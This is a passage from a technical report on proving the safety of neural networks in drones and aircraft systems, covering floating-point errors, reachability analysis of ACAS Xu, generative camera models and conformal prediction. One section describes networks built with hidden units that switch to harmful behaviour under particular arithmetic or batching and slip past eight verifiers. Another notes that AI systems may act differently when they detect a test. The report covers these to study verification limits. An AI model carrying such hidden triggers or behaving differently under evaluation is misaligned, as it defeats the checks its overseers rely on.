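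A radius of 0.62 allows one pixel value to change by more than half its range, or all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input image to change by 0.4 brightness levels each. If snow changed half of those values by half their range, the snowy image would be at a distance of 137, more than 200 times the radius. Increasing σ enlarges the radius, but heavy noise hides small vehicles. In Cohen and colleagues' best-known result, a classifier for ImageNet photographs was certifiably right on 49% of test images for distances up to 0.5. To keep such a guarantee in flight, a drone would have to run its detector on many noisy copies of every image.

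### When the deployed network computes something else

The proofs described so far usually concern a function of exact real numbers. Computers approximate these with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. The sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

therefore comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the result is 1 in both. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel workers, and *TAO* (2025) notes that the results can vary with the order of addition and with how the software schedules the work.

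Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's guarantee false for an ordinary trained network. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify the network as robust around it. Within the certified region, they found the image that came closest to being classified differently, then made random changes of less than one part in a million to try to change the answer. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the deployed network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

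Jia and Rinard looked for borderline images, so the 82 cases don't show how often this would happen by accident. On most images, rounding error is probably far too small to change the answer. But even one counterexample makes the verifier unsound for that implementation.

A dishonest supplier could do much more damage. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden units that calculate sums like the one above. The result depends on which arithmetic the computer is using, and the network uses it to switch between normal and harmful behavior. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same parameters. Another was sensitive to the order of addition. Using one software library on a graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in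 groups of ten.

They then tested eight verification methods, one of them in three configurations, and every method missed at least two of the hidden behaviors. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting limits are guaranteed to contain the exact answer, but the deployed network's answer may lie outside them.

A verifier's limits can miss a network's actual output if the computer running the network adds numbers in a different order. In a simplified version of the hardest test by Szász and colleagues, a unit adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it again. In 64-bit arithmetic, this order gives exactly 512, so the verifier's lower and upper limits are both 512. A computer that starts with 2^53, adds the ones and then subtracts 2^53 gets 0, because the next number it can store after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so it loses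 every 1 it adds. Szász and colleagues proved that if a computer may add in any order, there are always sums for which some order of calculation gives a verifier limits that miss a possible result. They also suspect that, in general, no efficient method can find the order that gives the most extreme result.

None of the eight environments tested triggered the harmful behavior in that hardest network. Testing the deployed version would therefore also have missed it, unless testers happened to use the right hardware and settings. When a military buyer receives a finished network from a contractor, the risk depends heavily on who trained the network and who could have altered it since.

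### Matching the proof to the machine

One response is to leave a safety margin. If the deployed score never differs from the exact score f(x) by more than e, then

deployed score ≥ f(x) − e

A proof that f(x) is at least e, instead of at least zero, would then cover the deployed network. An honest developer can estimate e by running the same images through both versions, but the two versions' outputs may differ by more on untested images. Jia and Rinard also warn that an adversary can design a network that magnifies tiny errors, so no standard margin is safe for every network.

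Fixed-point arithmetic removes much of the problem because it represents numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step. As long as no total becomes too large to store, adding the numbers in any order gives the same result. Szász and colleagues mention it as a route to proofs that hold in practice. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that works even on hardware with small errors. Suppose every value passed between units is a multiple of 1/16 and every weight is a multiple of 1/64. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/1,024. If the hardware's error is below half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. Many small chips already run networks in 8-bit integers, so this approach could suit a drone. The proof would then have to be about the 8-bit network, since compressing a network can change its outputs much more than ordinary rounding does.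 Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

Engineers can also try to verify the code that will run on the drone. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines whether general software-checking tools can do this, after earlier attempts had mixed results. It shows how code can differ from the mathematics using the function z / (1 + |z|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. The exact function never decreases as z grows, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. A proof about the code holds only if the drone performs the operations exactly as the verifier assumed. If the order of addition is fixed, a verifier can follow the same order and compute bounds that contain the deployed result. *TAO* points out that making calculations reproducible slows them down and takes engineering effort.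 Jia and Rinard recommend that a sound verifier state which implementations its results apply to. A buyer could then check whether the drone uses one of them.

The competition has addressed a narrower part of the problem. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that satisfied a specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input slightly outside the region, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the region, and the organizers ran the network on it using fixed software versions. If the output violated the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use the result to penalize tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules can't settle borderline cases for every implementation. The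 same network could still produce a different output on a drone with a different chip.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The competition's organizers look for them using networks whose correct verdicts they already know and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on the hidden counterexamples, while NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, received eight. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was written over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code and received no penalties in the main track. That record is reassuring, but trials can't prove that the tool is sound. Some researchers are developing verifiers that write out each proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it, and the organizers hope eventually to require this of every entrant.

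## Proofs about a controller and its environment together

Even a bug-free verifier would establish only what a network outputs for a given range of inputs. In use, each output helps determine the next input, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Suppose a drone uses the vehicle detector to follow a truck. If the detector misses the truck in one frame, the drone may turn the wrong way, and the next frame may not show the truck.

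ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, also works in a closed loop. One standard property of its networks is that they command a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Even if this property holds, the turn may come too late, or the system may reverse it a second later. Verifiers can now prove or disprove all the competition's properties for these networks, but each property concerns a single output, so the results don't show whether two aircraft will collide.

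To settle that, a proof also needs an environment model, which is a mathematical description of the sensors, the physics and the other actors. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one step of a camera-guided vehicle as

next state = D(state, C(P(state, e)))

The state might be the vehicle's position and heading, and e stands for everything else that affects the image, such as the weather. P is the camera, which turns the state and e into an image. C is the learned controller, which turns the image into a command, and D describes how the vehicle then moves. A safety proof has to cover every permitted starting state and every permitted value of e at every step.

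### Following every possible flight

Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a system could get into. Suppose a drone has to stay within 10 meters of a road, and let x be its sideways distance from the road. Each second the controller removes half of that distance, and the wind, w, pushes the drone by up to 1 meter either way:

next x = x − x/2 + w

Forward analysis begins with the permitted starting positions. A drone that starts within 4 meters of the road is within 3 meters after one second, 2.5 after two and 2.25 after three. The range keeps shrinking, so the drone never gets 10 meters away. Backward analysis begins with the failures, which here are positions more than 10 meters from the road. To reach one, the drone must have been more than 18 meters away a second earlier, so no flight that starts within 10 meters can leave the permitted strip. Both proofs depend on the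 limit on the wind, so a 12-meter gust would invalidate them.

For a neural controller, a verifier computes a range of commands for each range of positions, but the analysis may not preserve which command goes with which position. For positions from −4 to 4 meters, the correction in the example lies between −2 and 2 meters. If the analysis allows any correction at any position, it must include a drone that is 4 meters out, moves 2 meters farther out and drifts another meter, to 7. After one more second the calculated limit is 11.5 meters, although no drone in the example could get that far. The analysis is still sound, but it no longer proves that the drone is safe.

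Smaller ranges reduce this error. Positions from 3 to 4 meters produce only corrections of 1.5 to 2 meters toward the road, so the calculated range for the next second is 0 to 3.5 meters, close to the true range of 0.5 to 3. The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Dividing two variables into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 combinations, while five variables give 34 billion.

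### An attempted proof for ACAS Xu

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that an early version of ACAS Xu prevents collisions between aircraft. Its designers had calculated a very large table of what to do in each situation. To save memory, researchers then compressed the table about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks with 300 units each. Once a second, the system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. That network recommends either no turn or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

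Bak and Tran assumed favorable conditions for the system. Its sensors were perfect, its own aircraft followed every command exactly and immediately, and the other aircraft, the intruder, flew straight at a constant speed. Bak and Tran counted a collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Valid encounters had to begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart.

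Bak and Tran also changed the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before the networks received them. This left only a limited number of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on each one instead of calculating bounds on the outputs. The method works for networks of any size or design, as long as there are few enough variables to round.

Bak and Tran worked backward from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading, last command and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each group, they used the equations of motion to find the region where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. A program then ran the networks on every rounded state in that region and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the required command. It repeated these steps, going back one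 more second each time. If no states were left, that group of collisions could not happen. If the program reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, it had found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

The search usually found a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the system's aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe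 the same direction, but the networks received them as opposite extremes.

The favorable assumptions make these failures more convincing, because noisy sensors, a slow pilot or a swerving intruder can't explain them. The same assumptions weaken any proof of safety, because real intruders do turn.

Bak and Tran obtained such a proof after limiting the speed of the system's own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the program checked 3.7 million groups of collisions in about 32 minutes and found no way to reach any of them. The proof failed at speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and further refinement revealed a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

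The proof covers only speeds from about 680 to 820 miles per hour, which is faster than airliners cruise, so it covers very few drones. It also applies only to the rounded system. Bak and Tran state that a safe rounded version doesn't show that the original is safe, although engineers could build the rounding step into the aircraft and fly the version that the proof covers. The analysis also checked for collisions only at one-second intervals, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but the published proof doesn't include this.

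### What 1.5 million simulations missed

Bak and Tran then tested the original networks with random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. They drew starting angles and speeds evenly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude. They ran another 100 batches in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and the vertical gap between them was shrinking.

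| Encounters | Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | Fastest own speed in any simulated collision | Fastest own speed in a collision found backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Losing vertical separation | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 means that about 93% of batches in the second group would contain no collision. A tester with one such batch could use the calculation for a clean record to put the collision rate below 2 in a million. That limit would be correct, since the rate in these simulations was about 1 in 20 million, but the tester would still not know that the system could steer an aircraft into a collision.

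The simulations of level encounters would have revealed a problem, but the pattern of collisions would have been misleading. In the average collision, the system's own aircraft flew at 133 feet per second and the intruder at 998. The 150 million simulations produced no collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second. The backward analysis found collisions at about twice that speed, which a tester might reasonably have judged safe from the simulations alone.

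Simulation has advantages too. Earlier researchers had also simulated 1.5 million encounters, using statistics on how real aircraft maneuver and allowing for sensor noise, and had estimated the chance of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. The proof excluded turning intruders and sensor noise. It also doesn't show how often the collisions it found would happen. The rates in the table don't show this either, because real traffic isn't spread evenly over all speeds and angles.

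A proof at a single pair of speeds can also give a false sense of safety. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with one aircraft's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the other's at 185, took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu prototype safe at the same speeds in 61 seconds. The prototype could accurately have been called "formally verified" at those speeds, even though the same networks cause collisions at others.

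### Putting a camera inside a proof

ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, which follow from the aircraft's positions by simple geometry, but no equation gives the image a camera will record. Cai and colleagues give the example of requiring a car to recognize every image of another car 5 meters ahead. Nobody can write down that set of images, because it depends on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

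Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with an image generator. Their controller steers a small Cessna along a runway at 5 meters per second using a camera on the wing. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline, p, and its heading error, θ. The steering angle is then

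−0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-meter stretch of runway, and reduced them to 8 by 16 gray pixels. They trained the generator to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from these. The generator receives p, θ and two extra numbers, which account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as where the dashes of the centerline fall.

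They then fed the generator's output into the controller and treated the two as a single network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values. Dividing each pixel's range into two intervals would have given 2^128 combinations, but dividing the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each gives only 16,384. For each combination, a verifier found the largest and smallest steering angles that any generated image could produce, and the equations of motion gave the positions the aircraft could reach next.

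The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from almost any starting position if it is pointing roughly the right way. If it starts on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, it gets close to the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outward, which probably don't have enough room to turn.

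These theorems cover only images that the generator can make. The generator often produced flawed images when the two extra numbers were close to their limits of −1 and 1, so the researchers restricted both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. Removing images that no camera would record is reasonable, and it had little effect on how well the generator matched the training images. But the proof would not cover any real image that resembled the removed ones.

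### More realistic images

The runway method overestimates the reachable positions for the same reason as the analysis of the drone and the road. Cai and colleagues reduced this overestimate by treating the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one large network, then joining copies of it to cover several steps at once. On the runway problem, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs.

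They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since solved the grayscale version completely and most of the color version. The starting states cover distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second, divided into 10,000 cells:

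| Images | Study | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Failures turned up in about 35% of the cells, but most were unavoidable. With the brakes fully on, the simulated car slows by 7.93 meters per second every second, so it needs about 57 meters to stop from 30 meters per second. By that calculation, even a perfect controller would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states.

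Much of the progress came from having the program follow the car forward for part of the run, then work backward from a crash to show that none of the states reached so far can lead to one. This step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe grayscale cells.

For the color version, Akinwande and colleagues also built a new image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. In earlier generators, the extra inputs had no particular meaning, so nobody could tell which weather or lighting a proof covered. The new generator's images were closer to held-out simulator images than those of a generator 130 times its size.

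The images are still only 32 by 32 pixels, and they come from a driving simulator. An engineer might also have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify. In 10 hours of computing, the researchers proved 120 cells safe with a simple distance-estimating network but only 10 with a larger one from the original benchmark. The larger network's average error was 0.17 meters, compared with 0.38 for the simple one.

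### Does the generator match the camera?

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and the other two groups give similar warnings. Evidence for that connection has to come from measurements.

For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image that their generator could produce for the same position and heading. If every real image lies within a small distance r of a generated one, a proof that covers all images within r of the generated ones would also cover the real images. The researchers left such a proof to future work, and they measured distances only for training images from the simulator. New images from a real aircraft would be a fairer test.

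Suppose engineers apply such a test to 299 new taxi runs, chosen at random, and every image in every run lies within r of a generated image. By the calculation for a clean record, they can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of future runs of the same kind will have this property. Together with the extended proof, this supports the claim that at least 99% of those runs will stay on the runway.

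However, 299 successful runs with the controller steering would support the same 99% without any proof. The proof is still useful because it lets a person steer during the recordings, so nobody has to trust an untested controller with an aircraft. It also lets engineers reuse the recordings after they change the controller, whereas they would have to repeat ordinary tests. Reuse is limited because a new controller may take the aircraft to parts of the runway where the recordings contain few images.

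Checking single images supports much weaker conclusions than checking whole runs, though it seems to take less work. The runway controller uses one image per second, or 16 in a 16-second run. If 1% of images are farther than r from anything the generator can produce, up to 16% of runs could contain at least one of them. The braking system uses 238 images in a run, so at the same 1% rate, every run could contain one.

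None of these calculations covers conditions missing from the recordings. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. If snow hid the centerline, the real images could be far from anything their generator produces, and the proof would not apply, even with the same controller and equations of motion. The aircraft would also need a way to detect this mismatch during operation.

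### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want proofs of this general kind for far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that an AI system should have a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The ACAS Xu study had all three. Its world model was the equations of motion with a straight-flying intruder, its specification was to avoid coming within 500 feet without vertical separation, and its verifier was the backward analysis. The proposal is broader than strict proof because the guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

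Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. Testers can miss serious failures. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Attackers may search for inputs that cause harm, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Conditions also change, partly because of the system itself. Human drivers, for instance, may become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

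The hardest requirement is that the world model include every possible future effect relevant to the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can meet it for strong guarantees about the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a prover to work with. Even if they did, a system could hardly get accurate enough models and data about its starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that one proposal involving biology would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Changes caused by the system are a problem for world models as well as for tests, because a model built from today's traffic would also omit the more aggressive drivers.

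A world model can be inaccurate and still support a valid proof, as long as it allows for everything that actually happens. This partly answers Dickson, and it is why Dalrymple and colleagues recommend erring on the side of including too much. For ACAS Xu, the model could let the intruder turn in either direction at any moment, up to some maximum rate, so nobody would need to predict what a particular pilot will do.

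However, a model that allows too much can make safety impossible to prove. If the intruder is faster than the system's own aircraft and may maneuver in any way, it can always force a collision, so no controller can be proved safe. A camera model that allowed every possible image would be just as useless, because the controller might see a clear road when an obstacle is 5 meters ahead. A useful model has to exclude some things that are physically possible, and someone has to justify leaving them out. Well-tested physics provides most of the justification for the motion of an aircraft over a few seconds, but there is no comparable theory for the appearance of a snowy road or the behavior of a crowd. The dispute is largely about how many important uses of AI are closer to the aircraft case, where such a theory exists, than to the crowd.

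Supporters also propose building systems differently. One replied under Dickson's essay that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe. A critic in the same discussion liked the idea of code that carries its own proof but still found the proposals for AI safety "wildly unrealistic". Max Tegmark describes a small success in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and produced a Python program that did the same job. His team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition, whereas a property such as "contains a vehicle" has no definition that a prover could use.

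DARPA's CLARA program (Compositional Learning-and-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) also aims to design systems that are easier to verify. It funds work on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from stated facts by logical rules that another program can check. This could make the reasoning part of a drone much easier to trust. But if a learned detector wrongly reports that a snow-covered field is empty, correct reasoning could still lead the drone to land on a parked car.

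Some critics think the limits are more basic. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of self-verification are NP-complete. That alone is a weak reason to give up, since verifying small ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools solve thousands of such problems each year. Dickson's objection is harder to overcome because faster computers and better provers don't supply missing knowledge about the world.

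### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the labor of writing proofs was a major obstacle. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

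The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem proves that a test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so the theorems cover far more inputs than the tests tried. The work also uncovered bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude patched bugs before completing some of the proofs.

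People can trust the result without reading all 180 million lines, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this makes proof writing an especially good use of language models, since a made-up step does no harm except that the model has to try again.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project from November in which AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. People have to trust the specifications and the machine model, which total about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 of the 6.5 million lines of proof. The theorems describe single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover other ways of using the software's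 libraries, and they don't rule out wrong answers that cause no crash.

Researchers are also reducing the number of components that a proof assumes are correct. A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly into processor instructions, so a compiler bug can make the running program misbehave despite the proof. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind projects avoid this assumption by proving properties of the compiled instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers.

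Details left out of the model can still matter. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that encryption code calculates the right results. The proofs don't cover side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, which can leak a secret key even when the results are right. The developers look for such leaks with testing and other informal checks.

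Proofs like these could remove a source of failure in a drone. If the library that decodes its camera images is proven not to crash on any file below a certain size, it won't crash on a snowy image below that size, even though nobody tested one. The guarantee covers snow because the property doesn't depend on what the image shows. The proof doesn't help with whether the detector finds the truck in that image, because that depends on the image's content.

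Making proofs easier to produce removes most of the work of getting from a model and a specification to a theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs. For processors, the remaining work is manageable because people design them to follow a written description. An AI system might be able to redo the ACAS Xu analysis in continuous time with an intruder aircraft that turns, but somebody would still have to find out how sharply real intruders turn, probably from radar records that cover only the airspace where they were collected.

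## Conformal prediction: error rates for the next case

Radar records can also support a claim about intruders without a model of how aircraft turn. Suppose a program predicts where an intruder will be in ten seconds. Engineers can compare its past predictions with where the aircraft actually went, then find a margin around each new prediction that contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction is a method for setting this margin. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyze, and its guarantee applies to the next case from the same source as the records.

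### From 99 errors to a margin

Suppose the vehicle detector also estimates where on the ground each vehicle is, and its developers want a circle around each estimate that contains the true position 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, has four steps:

1. Set aside some images that played no part in training, here 99, and find the true vehicle positions in them. These images are the calibration set.
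2. Give each image a score for how wrong the detector was. Here the score is the distance between the estimated and true positions.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration images and α is the permitted error rate. With 99 images and an α of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 4 meters.
4. For each new image, output every answer that would score no more than this threshold. Here that means every position within 4 meters of the estimate.

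The steps also work when the answers are categories. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) define the score as one minus the probability that a classifier gave to the correct category. If the threshold is 0.7, the output for a new image lists every category with a probability of at least 0.3. If a detector gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.6 and "no vehicle" 0.4, the output lists both, so an operator can see that the result is inconclusive.

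The proof that this works is short. Add the new image's score, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99. If the order of the images carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the threshold whenever its rank is 90 or lower, so

P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 90/100

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) uses the same argument to decide when optimization software can stop searching. Their method cut solving time by over 60% while guaranteeing, with 95% probability, a solution within 0.1% of the best.

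The proof holds for a detector of any quality. A poor detector leads to a large threshold, which makes the circles too wide to be useful, but they still contain the true position 90% of the time.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent random draws from one population satisfy it. So do 100 frames picked at random from a single hazy flight, even though the haze makes their errors similar. A frame from the next day's flight is not exchangeable with them. If developers calibrated a detector on frames from the five Swedish videos, the guarantee would cover further frames from those five flights but not frames from a sixth. To make a claim about new flights, they would need one score per flight, such as the largest error in it. A trend in past scores would be evidence against exchangeability, but developers can't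 establish from past scores that the next flight will resemble the earlier ones.

The method also needs a minimum number of cases. The rank in step 3 can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 9 cases for a 10% error rate, 999 for 0.1%, and almost a billion for one in a billion. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the circle covers the whole map. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of demonstrating extremely low failure rates.

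### What the 90% averages over

If many teams each drew their own 99 calibration images and then one new image, on average at least 90% of them would find the vehicle inside their circle. Coverage is the probability that the output contains the true answer. Statisticians call it marginal coverage when it is averaged over calibration sets and new cases.

In practice, a team calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of images, so its coverage depends on which 99 images it drew for calibration. If the images are independent draws from one population and no two scores are equal, coverage varies between teams according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Around 6% of teams would have coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration images, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

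A cautious team can choose a larger score as its threshold. With the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th, it can be at least 95% confident that its own coverage is 90% or more. With only 29 images it would have to use the largest score. That is the same number as the 29 clean trials needed to rule out a 10% failure rate, because the calculation is the same. (PAC bounds, the subject of the next section, make similar claims about average error.)

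Vladimir Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that split conformal prediction automatically gives this kind of assurance about a particular calibration set. Other versions may not, including full conformal prediction, which wastes less data by using all of it for both training and calibration. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct an artificial score for which nearly 10% of large training sets lead to zero coverage, although the average over training sets still meets the 90% target. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) is another study of this problem.

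### Coverage at night

A commander may want to know how often the circle is right at night. The 90% doesn't answer that, even for a team with a perfectly typical calibration set. These figures are invented:

| Condition | Share of images | Vehicle within 4 meters of the estimate | Radius that would contain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 96% | 3 meters |
| Night | 10% | 36% | 15 meters |
| All images | 100% | 90% | 4 meters |

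The 4-meter circle misses almost two-thirds of vehicles at night. It could miss all of them and still meet the overall error rate, as long as it never missed any by day.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in medical images. They trained a tumor classifier on one hospital's images and used it on a mixture in which 10% came from another hospital. After standard calibration on labeled images from the mixture, coverage was 90% overall but substantially lower on images where the classifier was unreliable.

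The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The detector would use a 3-meter circle by day and a 15-meter circle at night, with 90% coverage in both. Coverage would then stay at 90% for any mix of day and night flights, as long as the developers know which group each image belongs to and conditions within each group stay the same.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough calibration images from every group. A sample of 99 images would contain about 10 from night flights, and with 10 scores the night threshold is the largest of them. For a group with no calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity. The snow row in the detector's test record is empty, so if the developers had listed snow as a group, the method would correctly report that the vehicle in a snowy image could be anywhere. If they hadn't listed it, each snowy image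 would get the summer circle for its time of day, with no warning.

Zhou and colleagues avoid having to list groups by hand. They train a second model to predict whether the first one is right, then group images by that prediction. In their experiments, this raised coverage on the unreliable images while keeping the outputs informative. It takes labeled examples from the deployment itself, between 200 and 2,000 in the tumor study, and the second model will sort some images into the wrong group. For groups defined by the classifier's true reliability, this lowers the guaranteed coverage by

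(1 + α) × share of images sorted wrongly / share of images in the group

If the unreliable group makes up 20% of images and the second model sorts 2% of all images wrongly, the 90% floor for that group drops by 11 points to 79%.

### Why no method can promise 90% for every image

Smaller groups bring the guarantee closer to one that applies to each image individually. But if every possible image were its own group, almost all groups would have no calibration images, so the method would nearly always output "anywhere".

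Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual image and still give useful outputs. Suppose a second population is identical to the real one except that, very rarely, it produces one particular image with the vehicle in an absurd position, say 3 kilometers away. A sample of 99 images would almost never reveal which population it came from. In the second population, a method with 90% coverage for every image must include the absurd position in its output for that image at least 90% of the time. Because samples from the two populations are almost always indistinguishable, the method must include that position about as often in the real one. The same argument applies to any position, so the output for that image must include nearly all of them.

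*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) credits this result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. The exact theorem applies when inputs vary continuously, so that no single input has a positive probability. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the difference hardly matters. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) looked for useful guarantees between one that holds on average over all cases and one that holds for each individual case. Later researchers cite it as evidence that even weaker versions of the individual guarantee are hard to achieve.

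The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible population. Developers who assume that similar images produce similar errors can say more about individual images, but the calibration set may not contain any images similar to a snowy one.

### Reweighting for a changed mix

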